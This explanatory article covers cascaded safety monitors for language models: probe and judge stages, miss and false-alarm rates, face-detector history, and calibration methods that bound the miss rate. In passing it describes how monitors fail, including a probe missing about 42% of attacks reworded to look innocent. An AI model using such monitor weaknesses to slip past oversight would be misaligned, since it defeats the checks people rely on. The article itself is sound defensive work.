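# Cascaded Screening for AI Safety Monitors: Guarantees Against Missed Dangers and Their Cost in False Alarms

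## What a screening cascade is and what "almost no misses" means

An AI safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and decides whether to intervene. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, use monitors to stop the few users who want help with chemical weapons or computer break-ins. Some of the best monitors are also language models, and they are expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that using a monitor as capable as the monitored model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

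A screening cascade avoids most of that expense by running classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, in order from cheapest to most expensive. The first stage scores every item. It clears most of them, letting them through as harmless with no further check, and escalates the rest to the next stage. This first stage is often a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. Activations are numbers that the model computes anyway, so a probe adds almost no expense. The expensive stage is often a judge, a separate language model that reads the text.

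The design is older than language models. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a face detector that ran each patch of a picture through a series of classifiers and rejected the patch as soon as one classifier found no face. HIV testing works similarly. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, explains that a highly sensitive first test picks out everyone who may carry the virus. Only those people take the second test, so it can be slower and more expensive.

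Anthropic has built such a cascade to catch jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give out what it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a month-long trial on live traffic, a probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a judge and the whole system flagged 0.05%. These figures show how much work the cascade does and how often it interferes, but not how many dangerous exchanges it clears.

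### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a numerical score that rises with suspicion, and the operator picks the threshold above which a case counts as positive. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who use AI (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a scan with a score of 0.6, which is positive if the threshold is 0.5 and negative if it is 0.7. A score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance of disease. Unless someone has checked the scores against confirmed outcomes, it is safer to read them as a ranking.

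An imperfect monitor makes two kinds of mistake, wherever the threshold is set. The miss rate is the share of dangerous items that the monitor, or the whole cascade, clears. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it ends up flagging. Doctors usually quote sensitivity (also called the detection rate), which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

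Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous items but also flags more of the harmless ones, sometimes many more. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. With the threshold set so that 1% of the low-stakes conversations set off an alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. The probes caught far more when 20 to 40% of the low-stakes conversations set off an alarm. A company could not refuse that many ordinary requests. But as McKenzie and colleagues point out, a false alarm that only triggers a second check uses computing time without disturbing the user, so a first stage can use a lower threshold than a monitor working alone could.

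Each rate is a share of a different group, and the groups can differ greatly in size. The base rate is the share of all items that are dangerous. If a company handles 10 million exchanges a day (an exchange is a user's request and the model's answer) and 100 of them are dangerous, the base rate is one in 100,000. A miss rate of 1% would then mean missing one dangerous exchange a day, while a false positive rate of 1% would mean flagging almost 100,000 harmless ones.

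Misses and false alarms are counted here per exchange, and a different unit would give different rates. If a user spreads a dangerous project over 20 exchanges and the monitor flags 19 of them, the miss rate is 5% by exchange and arguably zero by conversation. Anthropic's classifiers also judge exchanges, though they read the answer in the context of the preceding conversation.

### Three ways to join the stages

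Suppose the imaginary company runs two stages. The first is a probe that detects 99% of the dangerous exchanges and escalates 5% of the harmless ones. The second is a judge that flags 98% of the dangerous exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones it receives. The combined detection and false-alarm rates depend on the rule that joins the two classifiers.

Under the most common rule, the cascade flags an exchange only if every stage flags it. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, give the medical name for this rule as "believe the negative", meaning that a single negative result decides the outcome. Under this rule, the company's day looks like this.

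| | Dangerous exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Cleared by stage one | 1 | 9,499,905 |
| Escalated to stage two | 99 | 499,995 |
| Cleared by stage two | about 2 | about 494,995 |
| Flagged | about 97 | about 5,000 |

Of 100 dangerous exchanges, stage one misses one and stage two misses 2% of the remaining 99, or about two more, so the cascade misses about 3 in 100. It also raises about 5,000 false flags a day, or 0.05% of the harmless traffic, so the vast majority of its flags are wrong. The judge reads only one exchange in 20.

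The 98% in this calculation is the judge's detection rate on dangerous exchanges that stage one escalates, which may differ from its rate on all dangerous exchanges. Anyone who tests the two classifiers separately and then combines the results assumes the difference is small.

The imaginary company's escalation rate and overall flag rate are close to those that Cunningham and colleagues measured. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same system, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas their paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two definitions give nearly the same rate when only one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous. The imaginary company flags about 5,097 exchanges, of which 5,000 are harmless. The 100 dangerous exchanges and the two detection rates are assumptions, not measurements from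 live traffic.

The second rule is to flag an exchange if any stage flags it, which doctors call "believe the positive". Anthropic's first system against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one classifier to read the request and another to read the answer as the model wrote it, and either could block the exchange. The paper compares this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the other. The rule suits classifiers that look at different things. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, a statistical work on pairs of medical tests, states that believing the positive raises both detection and false positives, while believing the negative lowers both.

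If the imaginary company combined its two stages using this second rule, it would miss at most one dangerous exchange a day, since stage one alone flags 99. But it would also refuse every harmless exchange that stage one now only escalates, about half a million a day. The judge would also have to read everything the probe had not flagged, which would eliminate most of the saving.

The third rule gives the first stage two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues describe it for a probe that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system clears a request if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it immediately if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. In their tests, a cascade that sent about 8% of requests to the language model made fewer errors, on their weighted measure, than either the probe or the language model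 alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In medicine this rule is called "believe the extreme", and only people whose first result was unclear get the second test.

"Unclear" needs a definition, and one that works at one base rate can fail at another. McKenzie and colleagues sent the larger model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. Their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the two groups met near the median. At the imaginary company, an exchange with a median score would be entirely ordinary, and the doubtful cases would be a small fraction at the top of the ranking.

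### Errors in one direction

Fanshawe and colleagues point out that when tests are run in sequence, a patient whose disease the first test misses never gets the second. The second test can therefore correct the first test's false alarms but not its misses. The two-threshold rule has the same weakness, because anything the probe scores at or below the lower threshold is cleared and never reaches the judge. The upper threshold can prevent some of the judge's misses, but it also produces more false flags, and it cannot recover anything the probe has cleared.

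The natural response is to build the first stage so that nearly all its errors are false alarms. Klontzas and colleagues describe the same choice in radiology, where a threshold for ruling a disease out favours sensitivity and a threshold for ruling it in favours specificity. An operator can go further and offer a one-sided guarantee, which is a proven limit on one kind of error with no limit promised on the other, such as "This cascade clears at most 3% of dangerous exchanges." A monitor that flagged every exchange would meet that guarantee, so readers also need the false positive rate to judge whether the system is usable.

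Developers often choose thresholds by other methods. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimized a weighted average of several error rates on their validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on innocent questions about computer security. They justify these weights on the grounds that real attacks are rare and ordinary users need to be left alone. This is a sensible way to design a product, but it doesn't limit the miss rate. A higher threshold can let more attacks through and still lower the average if it prevents enough false alarms on ordinary traffic.

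Cunningham and colleagues came closer to a one-sided rule in an earlier version of their cascade, whose first stage was a small language model. They set its threshold to flag the "vast majority" of examples from in-house red-teaming, exercises in which people try to break the safeguards. They clearly meant to keep misses down, but a guarantee would need a number in place of "vast majority" and a reason to expect that number to hold for attacks the red team did not think of.

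### Two promises that sound alike

"Almost nothing dangerous gets through" can mean that the cascade clears only a small share of the dangerous items, which limits the miss rate. It can also mean that only a small share of the items it clears are dangerous, which is far easier to achieve. Comparing the imaginary company's cascade with two worse monitors shows the difference. One misses half of the dangerous exchanges while raising the same 5,000 false flags, and the other is switched off.

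| | Dangerous exchanges missed per day | Miss rate | Share of cleared exchanges that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cascade | 3 | 3% | 99.99997% |
| A monitor that misses half | 50 | 50% | 99.9995% |
| No monitor at all | 100 | 100% | 99.999% |

Every figure in the last column would look impressive in a press release, even though a company could keep a promise that fewer than one in 50,000 of its cleared exchanges is dangerous without screening anything. Fewer than one in 50,000 exchanges is dangerous to begin with.

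The share of negative results that are correct, called the negative predictive value, depends on the base rate. Altman and Bland (1994) illustrate this in *Statistics Notes* with a study of liver scans in which three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver. The scan detected about 90% of the abnormal livers, and 54 of the 81 normal results (two thirds) were correct. If only a quarter of patients had the abnormality, 95% of the normal results would be correct, because the same scan would have fewer abnormal livers to miss.

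This can make even a nearly useless test look good. When researchers had ChatGPT rate athletes' heart traces for signs of disease, most of the athletes were healthy and the model gave all the traces scores near zero. *ChatGPT's Limitations in Athlete ECG Interpretation* attributes the resulting negative predictive value largely to those two facts, not to any ability to tell sick hearts from healthy ones.

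The negative predictive value is still useful to a patient with a normal result, who wants to know the chance of being ill anyway. Sensitivity alone does not give that chance. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* advises doctors against using sensitivity and specificity in diagnosis, because both start from the disease, while the doctor has to start from the test result. It also notes that a test with low sensitivity can have an acceptable negative predictive value where disease is rare. An AI company, by contrast, is responsible for all the dangerous exchanges that pass through its service, and the miss rate measures the fraction of them that the cascade failed to stop.

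Altman and Bland suggest judging a test by how much its result changes the probability. At the imaginary company, an exchange has a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous before screening and about a one in 3.3 million chance after the cascade has cleared it. The risk has fallen to about 3% of its former level, which matches the miss rate. When a cascade flags very few items, the share of cleared items that are dangerous is close to the miss rate multiplied by the base rate. Dividing that share by the base rate corrects for how rare dangerous exchanges were before screening.

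That division requires a base rate, which a real operator does not have. The company can count its escalated exchanges and its flags, and its staff can read a sample of the flags to estimate how many are false. But the three missed exchanges are among almost 10 million cleared ones, and a person reading those in random order would read about 2.5 million, on average, before finding the first. The figure of 3 therefore has to be estimated from detection rates measured on known dangerous examples, in the hope that next month's dangers will resemble them.

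The resemblance matters a great deal. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe at one threshold on several collections of attacks. It missed about 2% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks and about 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to look innocent. If the first stage of the imaginary cascade missed 42% of the dangerous exchanges, the company would miss at least 42 a day, and its counts of escalations and flags would barely change. The company would therefore need other evidence to show that it really misses only 3.

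## How misses and costs add up across stages

In a cascade that flags an item only if every stage flags it, a dangerous item has to set off each stage in turn. Suppose stage one escalates a share d₁ of the dangerous items and stage two flags a share d₂ of the ones it receives. Together they detect d₁ × d₂ of the dangerous items, and a cascade of K stages detects

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

The overall false positive rate is likewise the product of the stages' false positive rates. Viola and Jones give both formulas in a 2004 paper on their face detector, and they measure each stage's rates only on the examples that reach it. The product is exact when rates are measured this way, even if the stages tend to make the same mistakes.

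The cascade's detection rate D can never be higher than the first stage's rate d₁, so if the first stage clears 5% of the dangerous items, the cascade misses at least 5% of them. Viola and Jones met this limit when they plotted their face detector's performance. Once they had lowered the last stage's threshold so far that it passed everything, that stage had no effect, and they could find more faces only by lowering the threshold of the stage before it.

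Commin (2009), in *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features*, gives a standard example of 15 stages that each detect 99.5% of the targets and wrongly pass 50% of everything else. Each stage is a poor classifier by itself, but together they wrongly pass only 0.5¹⁵ of everything else, or about one in 33,000. They also detect only 0.995¹⁵, or about 93%, of the targets, so they miss about 7%.

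When each stage's miss rate is small, the cascade's total miss rate is approximately their sum. For fifteen stages at 0.5% each, the sum is 7.5% and the exact figure is 7.2%. The cascade's false alarm rate is roughly the product of the stages' false alarm rates.

### When stages make the same mistakes

Testing the judge on all the dangerous examples is easier than testing it only on the ones the probe escalates. But multiplying the resulting detection rate by the probe's gives the cascade's detection rate only if the two stages' misses are independent, meaning that the judge is equally likely to miss a dangerous example whether or not the probe missed it.

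Some limits hold without that assumption. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two stages' miss rates, each measured on all dangerous items, and let M be the miss rate of the whole cascade. If the cascade flags an item only when both stages flag it, M is at least the larger of m₁ and m₂ and at most m₁ + m₂. If a flag from either stage is enough, M is at most the smaller of m₁ and m₂.

The imaginary company's probe misses 1% of dangerous exchanges. Suppose its judge, tested on the whole set, misses 2%. Out of 10,000 dangerous exchanges, the company would then miss the following numbers.

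| Overlap between the misses | Both must flag | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 |
| As much as chance would produce | 298 | 2 |
| The judge misses everything the probe misses | 200 | 100 |

When both the probe and the judge must flag an exchange, overlap between their misses reduces the total. The cascade has already lost any dangerous exchange the probe clears, so it loses nothing more if the judge would have missed it too. When a flag from either is enough, the judge helps only by catching what the probe misses, so it adds nothing if it misses the same exchanges. If misses overlap, assuming independence therefore slightly overestimates the total for the first design but can greatly underestimate it for the second. In the table, the estimate for the second design assuming independence is 2 misses, when there could be 100.

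Classifiers trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) ran three similarly trained face detectors and took a majority vote. At 50 false detections across the test set, the vote raised the detection rate from 91.4% to 92.1%. They attribute the modest gain to correlated errors among the detectors. A probe and a judge have less in common than those detectors, but a request worded to look innocent could get past both.

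Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms, where it hurts the design in which both classifiers must flag an exchange. Suppose the judge, tested on a random sample of harmless exchanges, flags 1% of them. If its false alarms are unrelated to the probe's, the cascade raises about 5,000 false flags a day, as before. But an innocent question about pesticides may look suspicious to both classifiers. If all the judge's false alarms fall on exchanges that the probe escalates, the cascade raises almost 100,000 false flags a day.

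The 15-stage example therefore depends on measuring each stage's 99.5% detection rate and 50% false positive rate only on the examples that reach that stage. If both rates were measured on all examples instead, the total miss rate would still be at most 7.5%, but the total false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Viola and Jones avoided this problem by training each new stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly passed. Those examples are harder than average, so a later stage has a higher false positive rate than an early one at the same detection rate.

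### What the stages cost

For two stages, the average cost of screening an item is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once and e is the share of items that stage one escalates. A third stage adds its own cost multiplied by the share of items that get that far. With a probe in front that escalates 5% of traffic, a judge as expensive as the monitored model adds 5% to the bill instead of doubling it.

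When the base rate is low, hardly any escalated items are dangerous, so e is nearly equal to stage one's false positive rate. Viola and Jones make the same observation about faces. A low miss rate is therefore expensive, since lowering the probe's threshold to catch a few more dangerous exchanges a day may send hundreds of thousands more harmless ones to the judge. At the looser settings that McKenzie and colleagues tested, a company would pay for the judge on 20 to 40% of its traffic.

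The formula also shows that a first stage saves money if c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂, the cost of the judge calls it avoids. A probe that costs almost nothing saves money even if it clears only a small share of the traffic. A small language model that costs a quarter as much as the judge has to clear more than a quarter of the traffic to save money.

### Dividing the miss allowance

A company with a limit on total misses has to divide it among the stages. The simplest safe method is to give each stage an allowance, with the allowances adding up to no more than the limit. The cascade then stays within the limit even if no two stages miss the same item.

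An equal split allows each stage a slightly higher miss rate if that rate is measured only on what reaches the stage. Each of the K stages then needs a detection rate equal to the K-th root of the overall target. In Viola and Jones's example, a ten-stage face detector with a 90% target needs 99% detection at each stage. They say this is easier than it sounds because each stage can wrongly pass about 30% of the non-faces it receives, and the whole cascade will still produce only about six false positives per million. Longer cascades need a higher detection rate at each stage, since 38 stages at 99.5% each would detect only 83% of faces overall.

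Splitting the allowed misses equally among the stages is rarely best. Suppose the imaginary company allows a total miss rate of 3%, and its engineers compare three ways of dividing it.

| Probe's miss rate | Judge's miss rate | Harmless exchanges escalated | Of those, flagged by the judge | Exchanges the judge reads per day | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.6% | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
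| 1% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 300,000 | 6,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A probe with a larger allowance for misses can escalate fewer exchanges, which saves money, but the judge is then allowed fewer misses and flags more of the harmless exchanges it reads. The middle row has the fewest false flags and the bottom row is the cheapest, so the choice depends on how much a false flag costs compared with a run of the judge. At the best split, moving a little of the allowance from either stage to the other no longer helps.

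Finding that point is hard with many stages because the number of stages, their sizes and their thresholds all interact. Viola and Jones called it "a tremendously difficult problem" and did not try to solve it. Instead, they set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate for each stage, added features to a stage until it met both, and added stages until the cascade met its overall target.

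### The face detector

Viola and Jones's 2001 face detector had to examine patches of each image at many positions and sizes. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, they report about 50,000 patches per image, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. The detector used simple features that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One of the first it used relies on the eyes usually being darker than the cheeks.

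A training method called AdaBoost picked the most useful features and combined them into a weighted vote. With only two features, Viola and Jones could set the threshold so that the classifier passed every face in their validation set and rejected 60% of the other patches. It still passed 40% of the patches without faces, too many to be useful as a face detector on its own, but it worked very well as a first stage because later stages could check the patches it passed.

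The full detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but it evaluated an average of only 10 features per patch. The cost formula explains why. In the 2004 version, stage one applies two features to every patch and rejects about half of the non-faces, and stage two applies ten features to the rest. The first two stages therefore average about seven evaluations per patch, compared with that version's measured average of eight for all 38 stages.

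Viola and Jones compared a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers of 20 features each. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was almost ten times faster. On a standard test set of 507 faces, the 2001 detector scanned 75 million patches and found 76.1% of the faces with 10 false detections, or 93.9% with 167. The false positive rate at the second setting is very low, but a miss rate of 6% would be a poor result for a safeguard against chemical weapons.

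AdaBoost reduces errors of all kinds, but an early stage must above all avoid misses. Lowering the threshold after training reduces misses but keeps features that were selected to reduce overall error. Viola and Jones therefore tried a version of AdaBoost that penalized missed faces more heavily than false positives throughout training. It halved the number of false positives in complete cascades with a 91% detection rate. Developers should likewise compare probes at the low miss rate where they will operate, rather than by average accuracy.

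### WaldBoost: one allowance for all early rejections

*WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005) replaced the separate targets for each stage with a statistical test developed by Abraham Wald, in which evidence is collected one piece at a time until there is enough to decide. The test tracks a ratio, R, which for face detection is the probability of the observations so far if the patch contains no face, divided by their probability if it does.

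Šochman and Matas used a one-sided form of the test, in which the detector can reject a patch early but can't accept one early. It rejects the patch as soon as R reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted share of faces lost to early rejection. If α is 1%, the observations must be at least 100 times as probable for a non-face as for a face before the detector rejects the patch.

Every series of observations that ends in early rejection is at most α times as probable for a face as for a non-face. Adding up all these series, the probability of rejecting a face early is at most α times the probability of rejecting a non-face early, which cannot be more than 1. Early rejection therefore loses at most a fraction α of the faces, however many stages there are, and the allowance doesn't have to be divided among the stages. A final threshold is then applied to the patches that survive every stage, and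 any faces it rejects are in addition to α.

The proof requires the true value of R, which depends on the joint probability of all the features for faces and for non-faces, and in practice nobody knows that probability. Šochman and Matas explain in a later talk that WaldBoost uses AdaBoost's running score as a substitute. In theory the score tracks R once the number of features is large enough, and WaldBoost estimates its thresholds from training examples. The method is weakest at the start, when the score contains only a few features and the detector makes most of its rejections. Zhang and Viola, in *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, criticise the first few thresholds for this reason and report that WaldBoost is fast but detects measurably fewer faces.

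### Choosing the thresholds together

Other researchers kept the stages but stopped setting their thresholds one at a time. Luo (2005), in *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers*, jointly adjusted all the thresholds of the finished Viola-Jones detector. One of the two algorithms Luo tried greatly improved the detector's performance. Dundar and Bi (2007), in *Joint Optimization of Cascaded Classifiers for Computer Aided Detection*, trained all the stages together to find polyps in CT scans. Their system ran much faster than before, with comparable performance.

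Zhang and Viola proposed a way to decide which faces an early stage may lose. The complete classifier, which evaluates every feature, will reject some difficult or mislabelled faces anyway, so rejecting them early adds no misses. Their method uses only the training faces that the complete classifier accepts, and it sets each early threshold just low enough to keep all of them. In effect, this makes the early misses overlap with the final ones, which is the best case for a cascade in which every stage must flag.

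Zhang and Viola gained more speed by requiring only one good patch per face to pass every stage. A single face typically matches tens of overlapping patches, and the detector succeeds if it flags any of them. At one setting, this change cut the average from about 36 features per patch to 16. A monitor could use the same approach if catching one exchange is enough to stop a dangerous conversation, but not if the first exchange it misses already does the harm.

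Separate thresholds have another drawback, which Lefakis and Fleuret (2010) describe in *Joint Cascade Optimization Using a Product of Boosted Classifiers*. A face detector that uses them rejects an item that scores slightly below the threshold at one stage, even if the other stages would have been very confident that it was a face. Lefakis and Fleuret instead convert each stage's score into a probability, multiply the probabilities and apply one threshold to the product. Multiplying by another probability can't raise the product, so the system can stop as soon as it falls below the threshold and still reach the same decision as if every stage had run. At detection rates above 95%, their detectors had fewer false positives than a standard cascade, but ran slightly more stages on each non-face, 1.49 on average compared with 1.35.

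*Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (Pang, Cao and Li, 2015) also starts from a rule that leaves the final decision unchanged. The rule adds up scores and rejects a patch when even the highest possible score from the remaining features could not lift the total above the threshold. With a probe and a judge, this rule would be of little use if the judge's score made up most of the total, because a high score from the judge could nearly always change the outcome and the probe could clear almost nothing. To save a lot of money, a cascade has to let the probe clear some inputs that the judge might have flagged.

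When a company decides what to escalate, it also matters how much the judge would help. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) studies systems in which any stage can classify an item either way or pass it on. The best policy is to pass an item on only if the expected cost of the later stages, including their mistakes, is lower than the risk of deciding now. The paper shows that escalating the items closest to the threshold can perform much worse than this policy, because a later stage may be no better at classifying those items.

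### Why the last stage should use every score

Once the judge has read an exchange, the company has two scores for it, but many cascades then ignore the probe's score. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows why this is wasteful: for a given miss rate, no rule produces fewer false alarms than flagging the items with the highest likelihood ratios. An item's likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the item is dangerous divided by the probability of the same evidence if the item is harmless.

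For an escalated exchange, the evidence is the probe's score and the judge's score. The lemma covers rules that use only the judge's score, so no such rule can beat the best rule that uses both. A judge-only rule can match the best rule only if the probe's score adds nothing once the judge's score is known.

A threshold on the judge's score alone treats two exchanges with the same judge score alike, even if their probe scores make one much more likely to be dangerous. For example, two exchanges might both get a judge score that is 50 times more common among dangerous exchanges than among harmless ones. The first barely crossed the probe's threshold, with a probe score 5 times more common among dangerous exchanges, while the second got a probe score 500 times more common among them. If the probe and judge scores are independent within each group, the ratios multiply to 250 and 25,000. With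 a base rate of one in 100,000, the first exchange has about a one in 400 chance of being dangerous, and the second has a one in five chance.

Real scores are rarely independent, and a company with few dangerous examples cannot estimate the scores' joint distribution well. A weighted sum is a common compromise, and Anthropic's cascade uses a weighted combination. With badly chosen weights, the combined score can perform worse than the judge alone, because the lemma's guarantee of improvement holds only for the correct ratio.

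### Promises about training data

In 2001 Viola and Jones wrote that their cascade provides statistical guarantees that the patches it discards are unlikely to contain a face. This is easier to guarantee than a high detection rate, because so few patches contain a face. They were more careful about the detection rate in their 2004 paper. AdaBoost has mathematical results about its errors on new data, but Viola and Jones said it is unclear whether those results still hold after the threshold is changed, and they changed it at every stage.

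They also used a validation set to check the rates as they built the cascade. This is better than checking on the training examples, but each adjustment fits the thresholds a little more closely to the faces in that set. A stage that passes all of those faces may still miss some of the next thousand.

Zhang and Viola guarantee that early rejection loses none of the training faces that the complete classifier would have accepted, but they say there is no similar guarantee for test data. In one experiment, they set the detector to miss 2.8% of the training faces. At the same final threshold, it missed 5.4% of the faces in the standard test set and about 10% in a larger, more difficult collection of 3,652 faces from the web.

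Early rejection probably did not cause most of the drop in detection on new faces. On the standard test set, Zhang and Viola found that it caused no practical loss of accuracy compared with running every feature. The complete classifier detected fewer of the new faces, partly because they were harder and perhaps partly because it had overfitted the training faces. Such misses count toward the cascade's total, so a proven limit on misses requires dangerous examples that were not used in training or tuning.

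## Statistical guarantees from a calibration sample

An operator can use dangerous examples held out from training and tuning as a calibration set to choose a threshold and prove a limit on the miss rate. The operator does not need to know how good the classifier is or how its scores are distributed. A bad classifier can meet the same limit as a good one, but it will raise far more false alarms.

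### The lowest dangerous score

Suppose the imaginary company has 299 such exchanges. Its engineers freeze the monitor, run it on all 299, and set the threshold at the lowest score it gives. The monitor then flags every exchange that scores at or above the threshold. This catches all 299, but some future dangerous exchanges will score lower, and the engineers want an upper bound on the share that do.

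Call the limit α. Somewhere on the scale there is a score q such that a fraction α of all dangerous exchanges score below it. Nobody knows q, but the argument doesn't need its value. The miss rate exceeds α only if the threshold is higher than q. Since the threshold is the lowest score in the sample, this happens only if every example in the sample scored above q. Each example does so with probability 1 − α, so if the n examples are independent, they all do so with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The company chooses a small probability of failure, δ, that it can accept, and requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative, gives

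n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, the answer is roughly 3 divided by the limit. The table gives the exact numbers, alongside those for conformal risk control, which has a weaker guarantee.

| Limit on the miss rate | Dangerous examples for 95% confidence | Dangerous examples for conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 3% | 99 | 33 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

A limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many examples. Raising the confidence level requires a much smaller increase, with 99% confidence in the 0.1% limit taking 4,603 examples.

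The formula comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to keep the more serious kind of error below a fixed limit and then make the other kind as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, also cover thresholds that miss some of the sample. The engineers sort the dangerous examples by score and set the threshold so that the m lowest fall below it. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds α is then at most the probability of seeing m or fewer misses in n tries when each try has a probability α of being a miss:

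P(failure) ≤ Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, m

The engineers choose the largest m that keeps this sum at or below δ. A 1% limit with 95% confidence allows no misses in 299 examples, one in 473 or two in 628. A larger sample therefore lets the engineers accept misses on the oddest examples and raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms.

Without this calculation, a threshold chosen so that the observed miss rate equals the limit can have a true miss rate above the limit. Tong and colleagues simulated this approach 1,000 times with a 5% limit, and the true error rate was above 5% in about half of the runs. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the error over them, did no better.

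### An average guarantee: conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs fewer examples because it limits the average miss rate. Suppose a future dangerous exchange and the n calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The future exchange is then equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest, and so on. A threshold at the lowest calibration score misses it only if it scores below all n examples, which has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). Keeping that probability at or below 1% takes 99 examples.

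If the threshold misses m examples in the sample, the condition becomes

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the future exchange as a miss, which is the worst it could be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove the result for any loss with a known maximum B, such as the fraction of a tumour that a program fails to mark. Their rule picks the least cautious setting at which

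n/(n + 1) × (average loss in the sample) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

For misses, the loss is 1 when the monitor clears a dangerous example and 0 when it flags one, so B is 1 and the two conditions are the same. If the examples are independent and the loss changes smoothly enough, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so a large sample leaves very little of the allowance unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a construction that improves on any valid method of this kind.

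The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the expected loss is an average over both the calibration data and the future item. If many companies each drew 99 dangerous examples and set their thresholds at the lowest score, their miss rates would average 1% or less. But about 37% of the companies could have a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% could have one above 3%. The 99 examples can therefore support a guarantee that the miss rate is at most 1% on average, or at most 3% with 95% confidence.

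Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show how much the results vary with the calibration sample. In one, they set a 10% limit on the share of each intestinal polyp that an image program fails to mark, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

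### Upper confidence bounds

A company that sets one threshold for its whole service has only one calibration sample, so it will want to know the risk of the threshold that sample produces. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the true risk is at most α.

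The engineers start from the most cautious threshold and work towards less cautious ones. At each threshold they count the misses in the sample and calculate an upper confidence bound, a number that is at least as large as the true miss rate with probability 1 − δ. They choose the last threshold before the bound reaches α.

Checking hundreds of thresholds does not multiply the chance of error, because only one of them matters. To choose a threshold with a true miss rate above α, the rule must first pass the threshold where the true miss rate is exactly α. It passes only if the upper bound there is below α, and therefore below the true miss rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

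For rare events, the choice of bound greatly affects how many examples are needed. Bates and colleagues begin with Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed miss rate. Certifying a 0.1% limit with it would take about 1.5 million dangerous examples, even if the monitor caught every one. When each example is simply caught or missed, they recommend the exact binomial calculation, which brings the number back to 2,995 and gives the same thresholds as Neyman-Pearson classification. Their method can also weight mistakes by severity. In a brain-scan example, the loss is 100 for overlooking a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out the diagnosis "normal."

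The next table compares the rules for a company with 1,000 dangerous examples and a 1% limit, assuming independent examples and scores without ties.

| Rule | Misses allowed in the sample | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate at most 1% | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Upper confidence bound, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

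Conformal risk control differs from the naive rule by a single miss. It suits an operator who recalibrates often and cares about the long-run average. The third rule is better for a safeguard against rare and very harmful requests, but it requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

### Only dangerous examples count

In all of these formulas, n is the number of dangerous examples in the calibration set, so adding harmless exchanges does not increase it.

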